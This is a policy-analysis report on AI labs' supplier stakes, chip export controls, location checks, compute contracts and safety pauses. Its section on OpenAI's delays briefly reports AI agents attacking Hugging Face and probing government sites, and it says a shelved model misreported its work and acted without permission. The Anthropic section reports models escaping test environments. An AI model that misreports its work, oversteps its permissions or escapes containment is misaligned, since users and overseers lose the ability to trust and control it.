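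The best time to ask for a safety condition is before Nvidia has committed itself. OpenAI's first leases in Ohio already have guarantees on agreed terms, and Nvidia probably couldn't add a condition to them without OpenAI's consent. But Nvidia alone decides whether to support the other 3.8 gigawatts of the campus. Without breaking any contract, it could refuse because OpenAI had broken a safety commitment, or agree only if OpenAI accepted regular inspections. OpenAI would still have the first 4.25 gigawatts, so a refusal would slow its growth without shutting down anything it already runs. Nvidia would give up the chance to fill nearly half of the campus with its own chips, which is a good reason to doubt that it will use the option this way.

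## Chip export controls and location checks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Companies lobby over these controls in public, so readers can compare what each company wanted with who owns shares in whom.

Ownership could influence those positions in two ways. A lab that Nvidia partly owns might stop criticising chip sales to China, which Nvidia has long defended. Nvidia might also come to favour rules that hold back the Chinese rivals of the American labs it has invested in. There is little sign of either so far.

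### Who wanted which rule

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, says Nvidia spent $5 million opposing it.

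Three newer bills are much closer to becoming law. In July 2026, over Beijing's objections, lawmakers moved them into the annual defence bill (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval they needed.

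Meanwhile, a Commerce Department regulation closed a gap that let Chinese companies rent, in countries such as Malaysia, the advanced Nvidia chips they can't import. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a licence too.

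| Measure | What it would do, or does | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips | Anthropic, Microsoft; Amazon in private | Nvidia, the White House |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Anthropic, Heritage Action, American Compass | Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), China's government |
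| Chip Security Act | Make companies track advanced chips shipped abroad | The same three groups | The same two |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, and press allies to do likewise | The same three groups | The same two |
| Remote-access rule (in force) | Require licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms on a large scale | Treasury Department and National Security Council, which wrote it; Nvidia backs a law to confirm it | Companies' formal comments probably still to come |

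The Wall Street Journal reported Microsoft's and Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act in November 2025. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) is the source for most of the positions on the three newer bills. ITI, a trade association whose members include Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, asked Congress in a letter to remove all three bills, saying they would hurt American dominance in global markets. An ITI spokesperson called this the members' "broad consensus position", but that doesn't show how strongly each member felt or whether some merely went along.

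The remote-access rule comes closest to the customer checks that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies. A data-centre operator in Singapore has to find out who its big customers are and who ultimately owns them to know whether it needs a licence, but it doesn't have to find out what models they are training or whether they test them. The rule also exempts many deals with American-owned customers in the five newly restricted countries, provided the exporter reports them. That exemption should help the large American cloud companies against local competitors, which gives them a reason to favour the rule that is unrelated to owning part of a lab.

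### How a location check works

The simplest way to locate a chip is to time how long it takes to answer a message. In a typical design:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered, and measures the time that passed.

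Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways. The chip can therefore be no farther away than

200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there sends the chip a message and gets an answer in 10 milliseconds. At the speed signals travel through optical fibre, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip isn't in mainland China.

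A smuggler can't fool this test by forwarding messages through Malaysia, because forwarding adds time and makes the chip look farther away. Indirect cable routes and network equipment also add delays, so the usual mistake is a false alarm about an honest customer, which an inspector can sort out. To beat the test, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key or get another machine to sign with it. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, studied this approach in 2024 and preferred it to satellite positioning, whose signals are easy to fake and hard to receive inside a data centre.

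The method still misses a lot:

- Near a border it may settle nothing. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer within 1.5 milliseconds, and many honest ones wouldn't.
- A chip with no network connection never answers. It might be in a smuggler's warehouse, but it might also be broken or waiting for installation.
- The check can't tell who is using the chip. A Chinese lab that rents a server in Malaysia leaves the chip exactly where it belongs.
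- It can't tell what the chip is computing either, so it can't reveal an undeclared training run or a skipped safety test.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott said the committee had seen reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks don't prevent remote use, so the remote-access rule is also needed.

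The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among about four options, including timed messages and periodic inspections of the customer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a company could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. She also objects that officials would have up to a year to impose the requirement, longer than in the bill's 2025 version.

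Her point about inspections seems right, and it is a good reason to combine them with timed messages. A company can prepare for an inspection it knows about, but it can't easily make a chip in Shenzhen respond as quickly as one in Kuala Lumpur.

### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025, Nvidia argued on technical grounds against building tracking features or remote off switches into any chip. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over suspicions that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained such features. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied this and wrote that a hidden way into a chip is a weakness that hackers will eventually find. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government access and turned out to have security flaws.

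Reber's argument is strong against off switches and much weaker against location checks. A location check in which the chip signs a random number doesn't let anyone read the chip's data or shut it down. But it adds some software that an attacker could target, and a government that started with location checks might later want more controls. The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act directed officials to study further mechanisms, so Nvidia had some reason to worry about what would come next.

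Nvidia's commercial objection was that foreign buyers would stop trusting American chips and turn to Huawei or another supplier. The regulator's summons showed that this was a real risk in China. The objection is less convincing elsewhere, because buyers in most countries have few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips, and a data centre operator that has been honest about where its servers are loses little by confirming it.

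In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But at a hearing in December 2026 he told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, though he maintained that the company had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Nvidia introduced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It uses data from the customer's servers and the timing of their messages to judge whether chips are in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United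 States to use the tool.

Nvidia now requires tracking for some customers, which largely rebuts its earlier claim that tracking would endanger its customers. But at the time of the announcement, the tool covered only a little over 100,000 chips, fewer than half as many as Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 alone. Nvidia also decides which kinds of customer must use it. A law could also cover server dealers and other foreign buyers, where smugglers may be easier to find than among established cloud companies.

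In March, Nvidia invested $2 billion in Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that is one of the larger neoclouds outside the United States. If Nebius's chips stopped responding to location checks, Nvidia would have to decide how hard to press a company whose shares it owns. A government that ran the checks itself, or at least received the results directly, wouldn't have to rely on Nvidia's willingness to press Nebius.

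### Anthropic before and after Nvidia's money

Anthropic argued for strict chip export controls well before November 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it. Comparing Anthropic's positions before and after that agreement is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a supplier's investment changes a lab's politics.

| Date | What Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did |
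|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei published an essay arguing that the success of the Chinese lab DeepSeek made export controls more important |
| March 2025 | Anthropic urged the White House to tighten the controls |
| April 2025 | It defended the outgoing Biden administration's plan to limit chip exports worldwide, asked for stricter enforcement, and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters |
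| November 2025 | Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic |
| January 2026 | At Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group whose aims include chip export controls |
| September 2026 | It left ITI because the group opposed the three chip bills |

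Anthropic does not appear to have softened its position on export controls. Amodei's Davos remark was harsher than anything in the company's 2025 policy papers, and he made it about two months after the deal, when much of Nvidia's promised money was probably still to come. He was attacking the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, and his criticism directly threatened Nvidia's sales. Anthropic also left ITI, publicly breaking with a group that included Nvidia and Google, which owned far more of Anthropic than Nvidia did.

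These suppliers did not visibly punish the lab either. Two months later, Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of its shares. Both may have been carrying out earlier deals, which makes the purchases weaker evidence of tolerance, but neither company appears to have tried to get out of them.

Nvidia's tone may have changed more than Anthropic's. In 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed smuggling stories about baby bumps and lobsters as "tall tales" and said that American firms should concentrate on innovation. Customs officers had reported cases of both kinds, although the goods weren't Nvidia's large AI servers. Huang's main argument to Congress in December 2026 was that a complete ban on chip sales to China would push it to build up its own chip industry faster, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Amodei still held that the United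 States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)).

There are good reasons not to generalize from Anthropic alone. Nvidia had no vote at Anthropic and unusually little leverage over it, because Anthropic could run Claude on chips from Amazon and Google. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back competitors. Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in July that the American lead over China was six to nine months and might have been 12 to 18 if Chinese labs hadn't trained their models on the output of American ones (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A lab that believed this would want strict controls regardless of who owned its shares.

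Nvidia's investment didn't silence a lab that had strong views, a commercial reason to hold them and other chip suppliers. A lab with none of these might well stay quiet after a similar investment.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI depends more on Nvidia and has said less about export controls and location checks. Its positions before and after Nvidia's investment can't be cleanly compared, because Nvidia first bought a small stake in October 2024, before most of the current arguments about chips began.

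In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House it favoured a system of export tiers that shut out China. That August, Sam Altman told reporters he doubted chip controls would work, since China could build its own factories or find other ways around them. The next month OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for up to $100 billion. OpenAI was still a member of ITI when Anthropic left a year later.

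This is consistent with Nvidia's money having made OpenAI quieter, but Altman voiced his doubts before the letter of intent, and OpenAI had other reasons for them. OpenAI is involved in a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi that depends on American export licences, and the Chip Security Act would require the chips sent there to be tracked. A lab that needs the government's permission to build abroad might be cautious about export rules even without Nvidia as a shareholder.

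In 2025, Microsoft twice took the side that would get it more chips where it wanted them. In February it criticised the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip exports because they restricted its data centres in friendly countries. In November it supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers like Microsoft ahead of Chinese ones in the queue for chips.

Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would have given it another reason to support the GAIN AI Act, since OpenAI also needed more chips. It is therefore unclear how much ownership, rather than Microsoft's own needs as a customer, influenced its position. The same uncertainty applies to Amazon's reported private support for the bill. Both cases show that Nvidia's business partners don't always support it in Washington. News of Microsoft's position came out less than a week before Microsoft and Nvidia announced their joint investment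 in Anthropic.

### ASML's stake in Mistral

In September 2025 ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, became the largest shareholder in the French lab Mistral. It paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, joined Mistral's strategic committee. ASML said his role was to advise on strategy and technology, though some reports called it a board seat. ASML also planned to use Mistral's models in its products and research.

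Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones, so it is at most a borderline frontier lab. Its tie to ASML is interesting mainly because labs have no alternative to ASML, whereas they can try another chip designer if one favours a rival.

In practice ASML would find it hard to use that power for Mistral. It sells machines to foundries and memory makers, which use them to make chips for everyone. If it refused to service TSMC's machines, it would hurt Mistral's suppliers along with those of Mistral's rivals. It could conceivably ask a foundry to favour Mistral, but Mistral buys its computing several steps down the supply chain, and the foundry would have no easy way to direct chips to Mistral.

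ASML's interests as a toolmaker and as a shareholder might conflict over export controls. The Dutch government has never let it sell its most advanced machines to China, and the MATCH Act would tighten the rules on older ones. Negotiators have softened the bill. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would allow it with American permission, Faisal reports. The bill would also give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

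ASML will almost certainly judge export controls by their effect on its machine sales rather than on its stake in Mistral. It expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. At 2025's sales of €32.7 billion, that would be roughly €6.5 billion, or €3.5 billion of gross profit at a 53% margin. If tighter controls held back Chinese labs, whose freely available models compete with Mistral's, and this raised Mistral's value by 20%, ASML's stake would gain about €260 million at the 2025 valuation. That gain would outweigh one year's losses only if the new law cost ASML less than a tenth of its yearly gross profit from China.

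The tie could have more effect on politics in Europe. When officials in The Hague or Brussels consider a new rule on lithography or AI models, they now hear from two of Europe's best-known technology companies with money at stake in each other's success. The investment may strengthen an existing alliance. In July 2025, two months before the investment was announced, both companies joined other large European firms in asking the EU to delay parts of its AI Act.

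### Lost sales explain more than shares

Huang has pressed for years to keep selling Nvidia's chips in China, and Nvidia acquired nearly all of its stakes in labs after he began. Its holdings in other companies were worth only about $7 billion as recently as mid-2025. Nvidia kept opposing export limits as it invested more, lobbying against the GAIN AI Act while negotiating to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI. If owning parts of American labs had shaped its views, one would expect it to have become more willing to see their Chinese competitors go without chips.

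Stricter controls would probably lose Nvidia more in Chinese sales than it would gain on its stakes in AI labs. Its stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, at the figures given earlier, are worth about $61 billion. If stricter controls raised the value of all three by 5%, Nvidia would gain about $3 billion once. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion a year. If Nvidia could win half of that at its usual 75% margin, it would earn nearly $19 billion every year. The controls would have to raise the value of the three stakes by about 31% to offset one year of that lost profit.

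This overstates what Nvidia currently loses. While chips are scarce, it can sell most of the chips that don't go to China to other buyers. Its Chinese sales of less advanced chips were $2.4 billion last quarter, about 2% of its revenue. But Huang worries mostly about later years, when Huawei might have used a protected home market to become a global rival. His argument may be right or wrong as policy, but it also serves Nvidia's interest in keeping a large market open.

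Nvidia's position on export controls changed in November 2026, for reasons that also seem to have little to do with ownership. Huang resigned amid a scandal over his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, and returned 11 days later at President Trump's urging. While he was gone, Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China even though it had permission. After his return, the company said it trusted Congress to decide which chips it could export and how many. At the hearing, Banks asked how Nvidia could now support a measure it had fought a year earlier. The company faced investigations by three congressional committees and a bill that was likely to pass anyway, which probably explains the change.

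Export controls aimed at China are also easier for a supplier that owns shares in American labs to accept, because they don't restrain those labs. A limit on how much compute an American lab could use for training would be much harder to accept. Nvidia would have two reasons to resist it, since it would lose sales and its shares in the labs would probably fall in value. None of the measures in the table would impose such a limit. The Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad, so its checks would not reach the data centres where American labs do most of their training.

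## Fixed computing contracts and the cost of delaying a model

OpenAI has signed contracts for about $730 billion of computing, nearly 15 times its current yearly revenue. It still held back a model for safety reasons in September 2026, and it also paused training twice within three months. These contracts are a bigger obstacle to a slowdown of a year or more than to short delays like these.

### What OpenAI has promised to buy

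AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion, counting contracts at face value even where they only set an upper limit. The four contracts below with published prices make up about $710 billion of that total.

| Supplier | Size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Signed; exit terms not public |
| Microsoft | About $250 billion | Signed; exit terms not public |
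| Amazon | About $138 billion | Signed; exit terms not public |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Signed, but the figure is a ceiling and guarantees CoreWeave nothing |
| SB Energy | 20-year lease in Ohio | Conditional; each lease starts when a building is ready, from 2028 |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | In stages, with AMD shares as the reward |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips designed with OpenAI | Announced in October 2025 without a price |
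| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts of systems, with up to $100 billion of investment | Cut; Nvidia bought $30 billion of shares instead |

OpenAI doesn't file public accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its contracted computing it could cancel. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and none of OpenAI's, but the difference reflects what each company has disclosed. Oracle has raised enough money to finish its current round of building for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Oracle and its lenders are unlikely to have committed this much money without some protection if OpenAI leaves.

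OpenAI's spending plans have shifted, and they exceed the contracts it has disclosed. In late 2025 Sam Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The company later planned to spend $600 billion by 2030, and by July 2026 it had raised that to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). The broker Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Some of the $136 billion difference may be unannounced contracts. The rest is presumably spending that OpenAI could drop without breaching a contract.

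### What a delay costs

If the Oracle contract runs for five years, it averages $5 billion a month. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, or about $4.2 billion a month. The average Oracle bill alone would therefore exceed OpenAI's monthly revenue.

Delaying a model costs OpenAI the extra revenue the model would have brought in, while its older models keep earning. The $5 billion a month it would owe Oracle isn't part of that cost, because it would owe the same amount if the model came out on time. These examples use the current revenue rate and a guess at how much a new model would have added. The last column subtracts the 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft, assuming it doesn't reach the cap on those payments.

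| Length of delay | Revenue the model would have added | Lost sales | Loss after Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5% | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 6 months | 20% | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| 12 months | 50% | $25 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to capefearadvisors. The two-month delay would add very little to a loss of that size, while the year-long delay would roughly double it. The cost of the year-long delay is also the hardest to estimate, because customers might leave for a rival with a better model and not come back.

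The $5 billion a month figure is also misleading about OpenAI's current bills, because suppliers deliver computing in batches and OpenAI starts paying for each batch when it arrives. Bernstein expects the yearly cost to peak at $184 billion in 2031, assuming every project goes to plan. If data centres are late or cancelled, OpenAI would pay some of the bills later or not at all.

The contracts create pressure to keep growing. To cover that $184 billion from sales, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by about 30% a year for five years. If revenue stayed flat for the first year, it would have to grow by about 39% a year for the other four. OpenAI has been growing much faster than either rate, so one lost year wouldn't necessarily ruin it. But computing isn't its only cost, and it depends on investors and lenders until sales cover its costs. They might be much less willing to fund it after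 a year without growth, even if OpenAI could afford the delay itself.

### Stopping training is different from delaying a release

A lab that postpones a release but keeps training faces different costs from one that stops training but keeps selling its existing models.

Fixed contracts matter more when training stops, because the lab still pays for any chips it leaves idle. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025. At that rate, two weeks of completely idle research computing would waste about $400 million. OpenAI's bill has certainly grown since then, though a real pause doesn't idle all of its research computing.

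The lab could also use the chips for other work, such as serving more customers. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude and 37% of those using ChatGPT said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, according to the analyst Nick Patience. The lab could also do more safety work. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors. If the lab has already paid for the chips, that extra work costs little.

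Reselling the capacity could even make a profit at current prices. In a second article in its series, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) finds that computing capacity sold on three- to six-month contracts brings in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. A lab with 100 megawatts idle for three months, under a contract priced at $15 million per megawatt a year, would owe $375 million for that period and could rent the capacity out for $1 billion.

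A lab's contract may forbid it from reselling the computing capacity it doesn't use while a model is delayed. Even if resale is allowed, the most eager buyer might be a rival lab that wants to train its own model, which would undo much of the safety benefit of the delay. If several labs paused together, those rivals wouldn't be buying, but the resale price would probably fall sharply.

OpenAI's pauses suggest delaying a model is costly but bearable. In July 2026, after its agents attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its research computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the statement on 18 August. OpenAI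 said securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a figure.

OpenAI had also begun to slow work on a model called Astra. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and its safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

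On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. It expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers kept running (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI has since resumed training with tighter security and no internet access for its frontier models (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

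### The model OpenAI shelved

Three days after the second pause, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

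OpenAI therefore gave up a more capable product on safety grounds despite its enormous bills. This is good evidence against the claim that labs can't afford to delay at all. It says less about what OpenAI would do if the delay were expensive, because this one was probably cheap:

- OpenAI had plenty of new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, only the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.
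- The faults were bad for business too. A company that uses an AI agent to run its software doesn't want one that misreports what it did.
- The gap was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). That was at most about two months after GPT-6.1 would have come out.

OpenAI would face a harder test if it had to hold back a model for six months because the model could help someone build a weapon, even though it worked well for customers and they badly wanted it. None of OpenAI's delays in 2026 was nearly as hard a test.

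It is difficult to tell how the shelving affected suppliers' shares, because other events could also have moved prices the next day. The Journal published the news after the American market had closed on 28 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the following day, when OpenAI was also holding its annual developer conference.

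Suppliers' shares moved much more clearly on 8 October, after the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's revenue. Investors had been sharing a figure of about $70 billion, but the report put it closer to $50 billion. CoreWeave fell 8% during the day, Oracle 6%, AMD and Broadcom 5% each, and Nvidia 3%. Cape Fear Advisors claims only that the falls followed the report. If the report did cause them, suppliers' shareholders care a lot about OpenAI's sales and would probably dislike a model delay long enough to reduce those sales.

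No supplier or investor appears to have publicly asked OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of the public pressure that month was on the labs to slow down, and it came from lawmakers and technical experts. Suppliers could have complained privately, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon all own enough of OpenAI to be listened to, but any such complaints did not change the decision.

### What Anthropic tells investors about slowing down

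Anthropic's commitments exceed the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz calculated from its October prospectus. An amended version a week later put the total at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Most of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, have made no long-term commitment to it. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

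The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for the industry to slow down. But as Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company won't slow frontier development on its own. It is willing to have safety evaluators working inside the company, but wants any further measures to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would give up for safety, as one might expect in a document meant to sell shares.

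Anthropic's debts are probably not the main reason for this condition. It owes about $70 billion over the next 12 months, according to Patience. The $131 billion it had on hand in October would cover that almost twice, even without the money it raised by selling shares in November. Its bills will rise in later years, but Anthropic could afford a pause of several months now.

If rivals slowed down too, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount, and it would find idle computing harder to resell. But its customers couldn't leave for a rival's newer model. Anthropic's position therefore makes more sense as a worry about competition than about debt. Or Anthropic may find it easy to support an industry-wide slowdown because it doesn't expect one. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

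Anthropic has voluntarily slowed some work. After its models escaped from test environments run by outside companies, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused nonessential training, 北京商报 reports. The amended prospectus warns that Anthropic may "imminently" reach a point, defined in its safety policy, where AI dramatically speeds up progress. Rijo says this could trigger extra safety rules. If those rules require a long delay, Anthropic will face the harder decision of whether to follow them while its rivals carry on.

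### Could a lab suspend its payments?

The labs' safety policies deal mainly with models and contain little about money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of a model with "High" capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework doesn't explain how OpenAI would pay for computing it had stopped using. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, did include a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times.

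Nobody outside the companies can check whether OpenAI's supply contracts let it stop paying during a safety pause, because the full texts aren't public. Anthropic has disclosed more. It can end its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire. It can also leave a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline. All of these exits require a failure by the supplier. The redacted passages might include a right to stop paying during a safety pause, but Anthropic would have had good reason to tell investors about it.

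Ordinary contract terms wouldn't help a lab that chooses to pause much either. Many contracts excuse a company from its duties when something outside its control, such as a flood or a government order, prevents it from meeting them. A voluntary pause wouldn't easily qualify, and these terms often leave the duty to pay in place anyway. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to put safety ahead of profit, which protects them against shareholders but doesn't protect the company against a supplier's demand for payment.

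A workable pause clause would have to settle at least these points:

- **Who can trigger it.** If the lab alone decides, it could invent a safety problem to escape an expensive contract in a slump. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or a government tester could confirm that the danger was real.
- **What stops.** The clause should cover computing for training and leave out what the lab uses to serve customers, who would still be paying.
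- **What happens to the money.** The lab could pay later, with interest, and the contract could run longer to make up for the pause. Deferring $1 billion a month for three months would cost $270 million if the lab paid 9% interest for a year.
- **Who may use the idle chips.** The supplier should be able to rent them out and subtract the income from what the lab owes, but preferably not to a rival for a large training run.
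- **What else the pause affects.** Purchase deadlines, such as those in OpenAI's deal with AMD, should move back by the same amount. The supplier's lenders would also have to agree not to treat the missed payments as a default.

The last point may be the hardest to negotiate. Bernstein thinks these contracts pose little near-term risk to large cloud companies, but more to specialist companies that rely on expensive loans. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds already yield around 15%, according to Patience. Amazon could wait three months for a payment, but a smaller company might run out of cash.

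A lab can get some of the same protection from shorter contracts, but they are much more expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and told investors that it cost significantly more than similar computing under its long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found prices two to four times as high for commitments of a few months as for five-year commitments. Much of the difference is due to the current shortage, so it would shrink if supply caught up.

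A pause clause would cost suppliers much less during the shortage, because they could rent the idle chips to someone else for more than the lab was paying. In a glut, they would lose most of the income from those chips and would probably refuse to grant the clause. Labs that want the clause should therefore ask for it in the contracts they are signing now.

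## Power companies: shared directors, founders' stakes and supply contracts

A lab that commits to years of computing also needs years of electricity. Labs, their owners and OpenAI's chief executive have bought into companies that produce electricity or hope to. The main ties, from closest to loosest, are:

| Tie | Parties | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ownership | Google and Intersect | Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion and take on debt |
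| Lab's minority stake | OpenAI and SB Energy | OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in January 2026 |
| Cloud company's minority stake | Amazon and X-energy | Amazon led a $500 million funding round in October 2024 |
| Chief executive's stake | Sam Altman and Helion | Altman owns about a third |
| Shared director | Adebayo Ogunlesi, at OpenAI and Global Infrastructure Partners | He sits on OpenAI's board and runs the infrastructure investor |
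| Contract only | Microsoft and Constellation | 20-year purchase from a restarted reactor |

### Stakes held by companies

Intersect develops power plants and batteries, often beside the data centres that will use them. Google DeepMind already gets its chips and data centres from its parent, and the parent's purchase of Intersect brings power development into the same company. The purchase does little to reduce outside oversight, because a power developer knows almost nothing about its customers' models.

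OpenAI's stake in SB Energy is more awkward because SB Energy will be OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. SoftBank, SB Energy's parent, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Nvidia owns OpenAI shares and has agreed to invest in SB Energy. SB Energy has less reason than most suppliers to act against a lab, because if it evicted OpenAI for breaking a safety commitment, SoftBank and Nvidia would lose money on their investments in both companies.

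Amazon's stake in X-energy funds a new kind of small nuclear reactor, and Nvidia has invested in another reactor developer, TerraPower. Neither developer had a commercial reactor running when Amazon and Nvidia invested, so for now neither has any electricity to withhold from anyone.

Microsoft owns no part of Constellation, which is restarting a reactor of about 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft with power. If the deal ended, Constellation could sell the electricity on the regional market, so it can risk a dispute with its customer more easily than SB Energy can. But Constellation is unlikely to have a contractual right to stop supplying power because of unsafe AI.

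### Sam Altman and Helion

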